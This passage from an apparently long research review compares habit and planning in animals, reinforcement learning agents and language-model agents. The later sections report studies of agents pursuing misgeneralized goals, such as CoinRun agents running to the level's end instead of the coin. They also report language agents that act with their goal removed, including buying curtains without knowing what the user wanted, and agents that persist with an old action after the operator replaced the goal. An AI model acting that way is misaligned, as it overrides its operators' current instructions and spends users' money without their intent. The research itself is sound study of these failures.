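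Cached values fail to produce this effect of overtraining. But the second robot is also worse off than one that uses cached values, because each unrewarded trip to the left strengthens its habit. Without an arbiter or some random exploration, it would never switch. If the operator steered it along the right-hand route 18 times, the old habit would weaken enough for the robot to keep taking that route by itself.

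### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

The term in brackets in the learning rule is an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal did and how strongly the situation predicted it. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) reports a dopamine signal in mice that fits this description. A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a central port. It then heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, which indicated whether the reward was at the left or right port. The researchers measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, at its rear, and in the ventral striatum, at its base.

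Dopamine in the ventral striatum rose after a reward and dipped when no reward came. In the tail of the striatum, it rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recording site, and it hardly responded to reward. Making the reward larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change the signal there. The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in how they moved explained little of the decline. It was also smaller when a mouse repeated the choice it had last made after the same sound. When the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, the same movement produced a larger signal.

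Greenstreet and colleagues then triggered dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain, on trials where the sound pointed to the port on the other side. Over a session, the mice became biased toward that port. The bias did not appear on the stimulated trials, which suggests that the dopamine taught the mice to repeat the choice rather than simply pushing them to move. Triggering release when the outcome arrived did not produce this bias.

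A value-free learner, which uses only action prediction errors, could not have solved this task alone because it would have kept repeating its first random choices. In simulations, it needed a second, reward-driven learner, and the two together learned faster than the reward-driven learner alone. When the reward-driven learner's action tendencies also decayed once rewards had become predictable, control passed to the value-free learner without any arbiter. The mice showed a similar shift. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it began to disrupt choices once the mice were getting about 65% of trials right.

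The evidence linking the tail of the striatum to habit is still incomplete. Greenstreet and colleagues trained mice to tell sounds apart but did not devalue the reward, so their experiment doesn't show whether the associations in the tail would persist after devaluation. The lesion studies of habit also concern a different region, the dorsolateral striatum. The researchers did find dopamine responses to reward in the rear part of that region, just in front of the tail. The tail may have other functions, because dopamine there also responds to threats.

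### Working memory in place of cached values

In *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, Collins (2025) found signs of value-free learning in people across seven datasets with 594 participants. In the main task, people learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of two to six pictures. Each picture had two wrong keys, and someone who learns from mistakes should avoid whichever one they have tried more often.

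People avoided their earlier mistakes when they had few pictures to learn. With six pictures, they no longer avoided them in four of the five datasets that included sets of that size. In two datasets, late mistakes in large sets tended to be the ones people had already made more often. A model that combined working memory with cached values couldn't reproduce this pattern, even when its cached values ignored mistakes. The best model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened the chosen key as much after an error as after a success. In simulations, the slow process performed at chance by itself, but it learned good choices when working memory guided enough of the agent's behaviour.

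*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reports a related result from a task with four options worth up to 100 points each. A rule that replaced the old value of the option a person had just chosen with the latest reward worked as well as one that adjusted the value gradually. The values of the other options still changed gradually.

Collins acknowledges that cached values may matter more in other tasks. People in the main task saw each picture only 10 to 15 times, and nobody tested them with devaluation. The slow process could be an early stage of habit, but these data can't show that it becomes a habit.

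### Why value-free habits suit artificial agents

Even if these critics are right, two kinds of control remain. Miller and colleagues' model has a habit system, a goal-directed system and an arbiter, and it reproduces the main findings on overtraining and devaluation. The researchers reject the idea that habits are cached values. In their view, cached values belong with planning in the goal-directed system, which would explain why brain imaging usually shows signals of both in overlapping regions.

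Value-free habits also have close counterparts in artificial agents. AlphaZero's policy network learns to copy π(a), the share of visits that the search gave to action a. If P(a) is the network's own probability for that action, each training step pushes the network's score for the action by an amount proportional to

π(a) − P(a)

This is an action prediction error, with the search's visits in place of a single action. In its simplest form, training a policy directly on reward pushes the score by

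R × [taken − P(a)]

where R is the reward that followed. The only addition is R, which makes the size of the change depend on how well the action turned out. A policy trained purely by copying lacks this term. Default policies are similar when they drift toward whatever the agent does. An operator who changes the reward can therefore change a copied policy only by first changing the behaviour that it copies.

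### Can experiments produce habits in people?

The evidence that practice creates habits comes mostly from rodents. De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to reproduce the effect in people. In one, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist on the same side. One group had 6 training trials and the other 99. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they would receive no more shocks there. The group with more training was no more likely to keep pressing the pedal that had protected that wrist.

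Ninety-nine trials is not much practice, but two of the other attempts used the task from the only earlier study that had found the effect in people. That study compared one day of training with three and tested just 31 people.

These failures change how researchers should interpret results from patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often do badly on devaluation tests, which many researchers have taken as a sign of strong habits. If practice doesn't change the results of these tests, they may instead measure how well people pursue goals. De Wit and colleagues favour this explanation, which also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that patients' planning was less reliable but their cached values were normal.

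Habits can still show up in people when the test leaves little time for thought, as in the experiment where well-practised participants pressed outdated keys only under time pressure. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence of human habits. It used two tasks, with training over several days, that varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. One of the tasks gave no rewards. The more often people chose a response during training, the stronger their habit was at test, as the value-free account predicts.

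The same study also supports critics on measurement. Nebe and colleagues compared their two tasks with four established ones, including devaluation, contingency degradation and a two-step task. They found no evidence that the tasks measured the same thing, and no association with the habits people reported in everyday life. A person who scores as habitual on one test may therefore not on another, and researchers can't safely combine results from different tests into a single account of human habit.

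### When planners look habitual and habits look like planning

The two-step task has a different weakness. When a first choice leads to its less common second screen and then a reward, a planner tends to switch its first choice, whereas an agent with simple cached values tends to repeat it. People show some of both patterns, and researchers have usually taken this as evidence of two systems.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged this conclusion in 2020. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they say they became suspicious when rewards had a negative effect in their data that neither system could explain. When they replaced the usual abstract instructions with a story that gave physical causes for each event, people behaved much more like pure planners. Their simulations showed that an agent that plans with a mistaken model of the task can produce the same mixture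 of patterns as an agent with two systems, which is why instructions could matter so much.

Better instructions don't always remove the mixture of model-free and model-based control. When other researchers gave the same story to 59 people, they still found signs of both, even after excluding people who had misunderstood the task. Castro Rodrigues et al. (2022) found that people given no explanation began with model-free choices and became much more model-based after an explanation. Knowledge of the task clearly has a large effect, but misunderstanding probably doesn't explain all the behavior that looks model-free.

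Researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a cached strategy can look like planning if the agent uses a richer description of its situation. Suppose option A usually leads to screen a and option B to screen b. An agent could learn four responses:

- after a reward on screen a, choose A;
- after no reward on screen a, choose B;
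- after a reward on screen b, choose B;
- after no reward on screen b, choose A.

The agent never predicts where an option will lead, yet it looks like a planner on the standard test. But its choices depend only on the previous trial, while a planner's also depend on earlier trials. An agent that keeps a running estimate of which screen currently gives more reward is harder to distinguish from a planner. It earned about as much reward as a planner in the simulations, and Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting detailed models to the agents' choices.

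Their results also suggest that people have little reason to plan in this task. In the original version, the simulated planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple cached agent on 55.8%. Planning helped more in a version with more predictable screens and rewards, where the figures were 64.9% and 59.4%, but there even the simple cached agent showed the supposed sign of planning. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that small changes to the design could make purely model-free agents look model-based.

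Better designs can rule out some of these strategies. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task in which the screens that the options usually lead to are sometimes swapped. A fixed response such as "after a reward on screen a, choose A" then stops working, but a planner can update its model and continue.

Even a perfect measure of model-free choice might not measure habit. Habits should strengthen with practice, but *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* reports that training on the two-step task did not substantially shift that balance in 33 people. The task therefore provides weak evidence about how practice creates habits. The rodent lesion studies avoid this problem because they use outcome devaluation rather than models fitted to two-step choices.

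### One network that learns while it acts

Even clearly flexible behaviour need not come from a separate planner. In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues made this point with meta-reinforcement learning, in which one learning process produces another. They trained a recurrent network, whose activity carries information from one moment to the next, on many related tasks. At each step the network received its previous action and reward as inputs. Model-free reinforcement learning slowly adjusted the network's weights. With the weights fixed after training, the network could still learn a new task through changes in its activity.

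The trained network showed the pattern associated with planning on a two-step task, although it was trained without a model. Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain works similarly, with dopamine slowly training a prefrontal network that then learns quickly by itself. Akam and colleagues' results suggest some caution, since a network that only tracked which screen was giving rewards could show the same pattern.

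If the courier robot had such a network and had trained in many towns where either route might stop giving rewards, it could switch to the right-hand route after one unrewarded trip. To switch before making any trip, it would have to receive the announcement as an input and to have learned what such announcements mean. A robot trained in only one town, where the left-hand route always gave more reward, would not have needed to learn either skill.

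### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning inside a network instead of inferring it from behaviour. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a three-layer recurrent network that ran three rounds of computation before each move. The researchers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure.

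The researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the network's activity. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board, so they were using information the network had computed. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

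As the network computed, some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target. The network sometimes replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation. During training, the agent developed these internal representations along with the ability to solve more puzzles when given extra time.

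Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans affected behaviour by changing them. They built puzzles with a short route and a longer one, and the agent normally took the short route. They then added the probes' patterns to the network's activity. These patterns marked squares on the short route as never used and marked the start of the longer route with the direction to take. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route. For comparison, they added patterns from random probes.

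| Layer changed | Agent walks the longer route | With random patterns | Agent pushes a box along the longer route | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The interventions are good evidence that the agent acts on its internal plans. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which it replaced a poor route. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a different type of network playing Sokoban. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

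This agent shows that "model-free" can describe how an agent learned without describing how it chooses. That doesn't mean the agent could pursue a different objective. Its goal was always to put boxes on targets, and its plans may contain only what that goal requires. A planner that emerged inside a network may have no separate reward function for the operator to replace, unlike a planner that accepts any reward function.

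### What remains of the comparison with the brain

In rats, damage to two regions of the striatum had opposite effects. A single network can produce both flexible and inflexible behaviour, but it could reproduce this double dissociation only if different parts of it had come to perform different functions. We can't tell from the lesions what each part computes, because damage to the dorsolateral striatum would make a rat more goal-directed whether that region stored cached values, value-free links to actions or whole action sequences.

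Matching brain regions to an agent's modules is therefore a mistake. The lesion results don't show that the dorsolateral striatum is a policy network or that the dorsomedial striatum is a world model. Artificial agents don't divide neatly into these parts either. AlphaZero uses one network for both its policy and its value estimates, and the Sokoban agent forms its plans in the same layers that produce its moves.

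Comparisons of function are more reliable, because a devaluation test doesn't require assumptions about what is inside the animal or machine. But predicting what happens after a failed test requires knowing what information can change the stored behaviour. The table shows how the courier responds when the left route becomes worthless. The cached values and the habit strengths both have a learning rate of 0.01.

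| What controls the choice | What can change it | What the courier does |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | rewards from the routes it takes | switches after 51 unrewarded trips |
| Value-free habit from 240 trips, weighted equally with planning | taking the other route | keeps going left, but switches after 18 guided trips to the right |
| Recurrent network trained in many towns | its recent actions and rewards | can switch after one unrewarded trip |
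| Planner with a table of what deliveries are worth | the announcement | switches at once |

The first three robots could all fail the same devaluation test, yet they need different remedies. Withholding reward would eventually correct the robot with cached values, but it would strengthen the value-free habit, because that robot would still be practising the old route.

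## Whether reinforcement learning agents change course when only the reward or the world changes

The accounts of habit and planning first differ in what they predict an agent will do right after its objective changes. If an arbiter still favours the cache, the courier goes left on its next trip, but with replay, search or planning with options it can already go right. These predictions assume that the planner's model already includes the change, which was often not the case in tests of agents built from neural networks.

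### What a fair devaluation test requires

The agent has to learn the new value. A rat learns that a food has become unpleasant by eating it away from the lever. Similarly, if an agent has no input that can tell it the new value, an experimenter can start it next to the outcome and let it collect the new reward there, so that it learns the value without travelling the usual route.

The agent must also get no corrective reward for its old route before the test. This is why experimenters test rats without food. With an agent, the experimenter can freeze the weights, the world model and the stored experience. A recurrent network that receives its last reward as an input can still learn while its weights are frozen, so the experimenter has to withhold that input too.

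The agent must be able to carry out the alternative. A courier that never learned to drive the right-hand route will keep going left whatever it knows about deliveries. Training a copy of the agent directly on the new objective shows whether it can learn the task. A second copy should go through the whole procedure with the value unchanged, because the extra training near the outcome could disrupt the agent's behaviour.

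### Storing where actions lead

Some agents should pass a devaluation test without planning at all. In 1993 Peter Dayan proposed the successor representation, which stores how often the agent can expect to visit each place after an action, and keeps the rewards separately:

M(s, a, s′) = Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in s′ after t + 1 steps), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′) × R(s′), summed over the places s′

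Here M is the expected number of visits to s′, with later visits discounted, if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. R(s′) is the reward at s′.

Suppose each of the robot courier's routes passes along one street before reaching its depot, and γ is 0.9. Going left reaches the left depot on the second step, so M is 0.9 and the value of going left is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value of going right is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. When the operator announces that deliveries on the left earn nothing, the value of going left becomes 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the robot goes right on its next trip.

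Now suppose the payments stay the same but roadworks reroute the streets, so that the left street leads to the right depot and the right street to the left one. The robot learns this by starting several trips partway along each street. A planner would combine the new facts with what it knows about the junction and go right, toward the payment of 10. The robot with the successor representation has updated its predictions for the streets but not for the junction, so it goes left and earns 6. Further trips don't correct this. The value of left falls toward 5.4 but never below it, and the value of right stays at 5.4 because the robot never goes there. With a learning rate of 0.1, replaying each route seven times would fix the problem.

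Simulations in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* show the same contrast in a maze. After exploring at random, an agent learned about a new reward by being placed on it, and could immediately take the shortest path to it from the starting square. In another test, a barrier blocked the path to a familiar reward. The agent experienced the barrier only from the square beside it, and its stored values would still have led it from the starting square toward the barrier. The agent failed this second test under every setting of the model's parameters.

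The successor representation can fail to adapt even when only the reward changes, because its stored predictions of future states, M, depend on the agent's usual policy. Suppose the left street ends at two doors, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 2, and the robot always chooses the first. If the reward behind the second door rises to 20, the robot's predictions at the junction still include almost no visits to that door, so its estimate of the value of going left hardly rises.

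In 2017 Ida Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people show the same pattern. People learned two sequences of places that ended in different rewards. They then restarted partway along the sequences and found that either the rewards or the connections between places had been swapped. When asked again about the two starting points, people revised their preferences after both kinds of change, but more after the change in rewards. A pure planner would have handled both changes equally well, and a pure successor representation would not have adjusted to the new connections, so the researchers suggested that people combine the two methods.

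A planner could also produce this difference if it learned new rewards faster than new connections. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with learning rates of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for connections. Researchers therefore need to check that people have learned both changes equally well before attributing the difference to stored predictions.

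### Agents that accept any reward

Engineers have extended the successor representation to agents that learn from recordings without rewards and receive an objective only afterwards. In one such design, called the forward–backward representation, two networks F and B approximate M. The operator's reward function r becomes a list of numbers z, and the agent picks its action from z:

z = average of r(s, a) × B(s, a) over the recordings

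chosen action = the a that maximises F(s, a, z) · z

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Giving this agent a new objective requires computing one average and no further training, provided that z resembles the objectives the agent practised.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* that the design fails when the world varies. If the recordings come from several layouts of the same rooms, the networks average over the possible door positions, and the resulting policy suits none of the layouts. They added a network that takes a short recording from the current layout, again without rewards, and gives F a description of that layout. In changing environments, this earned up to twice as much reward as earlier methods, including in layouts absent from training. An operator can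 therefore change such an agent's objective by supplying only a reward function, but moving the agent to a new building also requires a short recording from that building.

### The local-change tests

Model-based agents should pass both kinds of test, since they can recompute everything from their model. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) tests this expectation with an experiment called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The environment has two end points, T1 and T2. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2, so from most places the agent does best by heading for T1. After the agent has mastered this task, the reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward but never travels to T1 from outside the zone. The researchers then start it midway between the end points and record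 how often it reaches T2.

Their measure, regret, adds up the training steps the agent still needs, weighting each by the share of test runs that fail to reach T2. An agent that heads for T2 immediately scores 0. On a small grid, the results in thousands of steps were:

| Method | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | Regret after the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values (Q-learning) | 68.3 | 39.5 |
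| Full planning with a learned model | 7.3 | 0 |
| Planning that updates only the current state | 10.3 | 1.7 |
| Model that predicts one step ahead | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| Model that predicts two steps ahead | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| Model that predicts five steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The full planner scored 0 even when the researchers slowed its learning tenfold. Looking further ahead helped the agent learn a single task but made it much worse at adapting. A prediction of where the agent will be in five steps depends on what it does in between, so a world model can itself contain a habit, as this one did with the old policy.

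The researchers also tested MuZero on a task where an underpowered car has to climb a hill. Its best regret was 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for a method that uses cached values. MuZero adapted better than a habit would, but not immediately. Doubling its search from 50 to 100 simulations made little difference. The amount of random noise in the policy prior had a larger effect, and regret was lowest with moderate noise.

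In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test to pass or fail. An agent passes if it can earn nearly the best possible reward from any starting point while training only near T1. They froze all learning during each evaluation. On a simulated arm with two targets, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed. PlaNet's failure is more surprising because it searches for action sequences in its world model and has no learned policy or value function to slow its adaptation.

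The agents failed because their models predicted the wrong rewards. Both agents trained their models on a large store of past experience, most of which came from when T1 gave a reward of 4, so the models overestimated the new reward there. When Wan and colleagues cleared this store when the reward changed, the models learned the correct reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks tend to forget what they learned from data they no longer train on, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

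Adapting partially can earn an agent less reward than not adapting at all. In a grid version of the test, two planners with limited updates lost their preference for T1 without acquiring one for T2. They mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing, while an agent with cached values kept going to T1 and received a reward of 1.

LoCA meets most of the conditions for a fair test, but it compares the agent's performance with the best achievable reward, not with a control agent whose reward stays the same. Training in one corner can cause forgetting even if the reward there stays at 4. A control agent trained in the same corner with the reward still at 4 would make it possible to measure how much of the failure came from the new reward and how much from the narrow training.

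### Forgetting only what is out of date

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, solved the problem by changing which memories the agent discards. Their replay buffer drops the oldest record from the same neighbourhood as the new one, once that neighbourhood holds enough records, whereas an ordinary buffer drops its oldest record overall when it is full. New experience near T1 therefore replaces only old experience near T1. A small network, trained at the start on random movement, classes states as neighbours if few actions separate them.

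With local forgetting, DreamerV2, PlaNet and a neural-network version of Dyna all reached nearly the best possible reward. DreamerV2 estimated the reward at T1 as about 2.5 with a large ordinary store and about 1 with local forgetting, which was correct. In the car task, the new store also needed only about 30,000 records instead of 4.5 million. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) shows that the same three kinds of agent can also adapt when different parts of the environment have separate models.

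These repairs show that agents that plan with neural networks can avoid the earlier failures. The tests were small, however. In the arm task, the agent needed only about 25 actions to reach a target and could explore well enough by moving randomly.

### Newer agents in a changed world

Old experience still causes problems for DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, trained it to make a simulated figure walk, then either doubled gravity or halved the strength of the figure's motors. One copy continued training with all its old experience. Another kept only the most recent 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 records. A third kept its records but relearned its model of movement from scratch.

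| Change and response | Average score, first 30,000 frames | Average score, next 60,000 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Double gravity, keep everything | 268 | 256 |
| Double gravity, relearn the model | 171 | 441 |
| Double gravity, discard old records | 323 | 459 |
| Half motor strength, keep everything | 172 | 173 |
| Half motor strength, relearn the model | 183 | 440 |
| Half motor strength, discard old records | 278 | 467 |

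Discarding old records gave the fastest recovery, and relearning the model caught up later. But when gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept everything returned to its original score of about 900, while the one that discarded records levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still accurate after the milder change. Yang used one trained agent and one walking task, so the point at which discarding records starts to help could be quite different for other agents and tasks.

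All three copies kept receiving rewards, so this experiment measures recovery with practice. *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) describes a DreamerV3 robot that adapts to changed dynamics without receiving rewards. It updates only the part of its model that predicts movement and keeps the reward predictor fixed, so the policy can practise for its original objective using experience simulated by the model. To change the objective, an operator would need to replace the reward predictor and leave the movement model as it is.

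Recent evidence on that reverse case is scarcer. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a DreamerV3-based car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the real vehicle and 10,000 to adapt to a single change in its handling. The researchers left changes in reward to future work. LoCA therefore remains the more direct evidence about new objectives, although the agents tested with it are several years old.

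### When the agent learned a different goal

An agent can also fail after a change because it never learned the intended objective. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but missed the coin.

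In CoinRun, the reward was the same in training and testing, so no stored value had gone out of date. Getting the coin and reaching the end had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned to reach the end, which was not the intended objective. However, a simple tendency to run right would look much the same. Mazes give better evidence of a goal because each layout requires different turns. Agents trained with cheese always in the top right corner found their way to that corner in new mazes, even when the cheese was somewhere else.

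Varied training reduces the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin more often when its position varied in more of the training levels. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find them anywhere, so the coin's position only had to vary enough to separate it from the end of the level.

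An ordinary devaluation test could mislead an observer about this agent. If the operator made the coin worthless, the agent would still run to the end, and the observer might attribute this to an old habit. Signaling the coin's new value more clearly would not change the agent's behavior, because the coin's value never guided it.

### Worse scores on easier games

Agents can also depend on a misleading cue while pursuing the right goal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) created HackAtari, a collection of simplified Atari games. In one version of a road-crossing game, all the cars stand still. Agents trained on the original games scored substantially worse overall on the simplified ones.

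In the table-tennis game Pong, the computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so an agent can work out the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. In a simplified version, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. This should make the game easier, but agents that relied on the opponent's paddle played worse because they had lost that cue, though they may still have been trying to win points.

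Blüml and colleagues also tested about 130 people on 15 of the games. People's scores rose on 13 and fell on two, whereas IMPALA, the strongest of the pixel-based agents on the variations, lost more than half its score on 10. The comparison somewhat favours people, who had 15 minutes on each new version and could learn as they played, while the agents' training had ended. Most of the agents were established model-free designs trained on one game each. Describing the screen as objects and their positions helped, and agents that applied decision trees to these descriptions lost less than 30% of their score on nine of the 15 games.

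### Four causes of persistence

An agent may keep to its old course because its value estimates, action tendencies or model of the world are out of date, or because it learned the wrong goal. The courier example can illustrate all four causes. If the left depot always had a red door during training, for instance, the courier might have learned to seek the red door rather than the depot.

| Cause | What is wrong in the courier | Test that identifies it |
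|---|---|---|
| Stale values | Its model predicts 0 at the left depot, but its cached value for going left is still 10 | Let it replay both routes without driving. It then goes right. |
| Stale action tendency | Its values are correct, but its policy still favours left | Choose the route from its values instead of its policy. It then goes right. |
| Stale model | It predicts a payment of 10 at the left depot, or expects a closed road to be open | Compare its predictions with the facts. Replay helps only after the predictions are corrected. |
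| Wrongly learned goal | It drives to red doors, whatever they pay | Before changing any payment, move the red door to the other depot. It follows the door. |

The experimenter has to run the last test before the payments change, while the agent still appears to be doing what the operator wants. The other three require access to the agent's predictions or values. Without that access, an experimenter can start the courier robot from the opposite side of the junction. A robot that has stored only the movement "turn left" will still turn left and so take the other route, while one with a stale value for the left depot will turn right to reach it.

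Under this scheme, PlaNet's failure in the local-change tests must have come from its model, because it has no cached values or policy. DreamerV2 has a model, cached values and a policy, but correcting the experience behind its reward predictions was enough to change its behaviour, so its values and policy could evidently adapt. The diagnosis for MuZero is less certain because its model, values and policy prior all retain traces of the old task. Several causes can also act together, as the outdated policy prior and value network did in Tamassia and Böhmer's changed mazes. If an operator removes one cause and sees no improvement, that doesn't show the cause was harmless.

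## Whether language model agents keep acting on a replaced goal

A language model agent receives its goal as text, so an operator can change the goal by rewriting a sentence. An experimenter can therefore imitate outcome devaluation easily by letting the agent work toward one goal, putting a different goal in its instructions, and recording its next action before it receives any correction. An announcement alone doesn't change cached values, but a language model that still takes the old action does so with the new goal in its input.

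### Acting without a readable goal

In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) first tested what agents do when their goal is removed. They took 400 situations from recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple science experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions. The instructions allowed the models to ask the user a question instead of acting. The table shows how often the models acted anyway.

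| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5% | 91.8% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% |

Models generally acted more often when the history suggested an obvious next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. In situations like this in ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

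Acting isn't always a mistake here. Continuing the earlier actions may be a reasonable guess, since they came from a run with a real goal, and some actions suit many goals. Purchases are harder to defend. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acted 960 times in WebShop, and in 920 of those cases it acknowledged in its reasoning that the requirements were missing. A language model judge classed all 920 actions as depending on the missing details. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that it had no explicit goal, took the earlier choice of grey curtains as a sign of what the user wanted, and bought them.

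Not asking for missing information also lowered success over whole runs. GPT-5.6-Sol completed 84% of ScienceWorld tasks when given the full description and 52% when given an incomplete one, although it could have asked for the rest. In 62 matched pairs of runs, it succeeded with the full description but failed with the incomplete one, and it never asked in 59 of those failures.

### Replacing the goal with a conflicting one

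Removing a goal doesn't show whether an agent will follow a new one. In a test closer to devaluation, Liu and colleagues kept the history and the observation but substituted a task for which the recorded next action was wrong. If the recorded action was to select blue on a product page, the new task might ask for red. The researchers replayed each case to confirm that an agent could still complete the new task from that point. They built 458 cases, sampled five responses to each, and measured

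action persistence = responses that repeat the recorded action ÷ all responses

The researchers tested seven open-weight models before and during fine-tuning on recorded runs. The table shows five of the models before fine-tuning and after 800 training steps.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.4% → 21.1% | 0.5% → 10.2% | 10.0% → 8.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
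| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

Persistence in acting on the replaced goal rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Reinforcement learning also raised Qwen3-4B's persistence in WebShop from 10.0% to 34.8%. More practice made the old action harder to displace, as it does in overtrained rats.

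Part of the rise in persistence could come from models learning the required format, because the score counts an unreadable response as not repeating the action. A model that hasn't yet learned the format will therefore seem flexible. But persistence also rose between steps 20 and 800 in 20 of the 21 combinations, after the models had some practice with the format. Fine-tuning also makes models more likely to choose the recorded action in general. Comparing persistence with how often the same model takes that action under the original task would show how much its choice depends on the goal.

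Liu and colleagues suggest that the models learn a shortcut. The history in a recorded run often makes the next action predictable, so a model can imitate the run without checking the task. They measured attention, the weight a model gives each part of its input as it writes. During training, attention to the task description generally fell and attention to the current observation rose. This is indirect evidence for the shortcut, because text after the description can also carry information about the task.

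### Stating the new goal and taking the old action

Persistence rose between steps 20 and 800 in all three environments even when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that restated the task before every action. A correct statement of the goal is weak evidence that the goal controls the action. In one case, the model correctly wrote that two cellphones had to go in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

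In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) separated failures to track a goal from failures to act on it. They turned single requests into conversations in which the user revised details or moved to a related task. When they asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted, it was right 98% of the time after one revised detail, 89% after one change of task and 82% after two. Some failures therefore come from losing track of the goal.

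Other failures remain even when the model has the right goal. After the task changed, restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when it received the request in a single message. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar gap in models writing code. Researchers could often read the next step from the models' internal activity even when the code they wrote failed to carry it out.

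### Training a model to depend on its goal

Liu and colleagues also developed a training loss that makes a model's predictions depend more on the task. For each recorded response, they find a similar but distinct task and measure how improbable the response is under each description. The measure is the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when the model finds the response likely. The method then compares

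ratio = loss under the similar task ÷ loss under the original task

A high ratio means that the response depends strongly on which task the model was given. Training minimises

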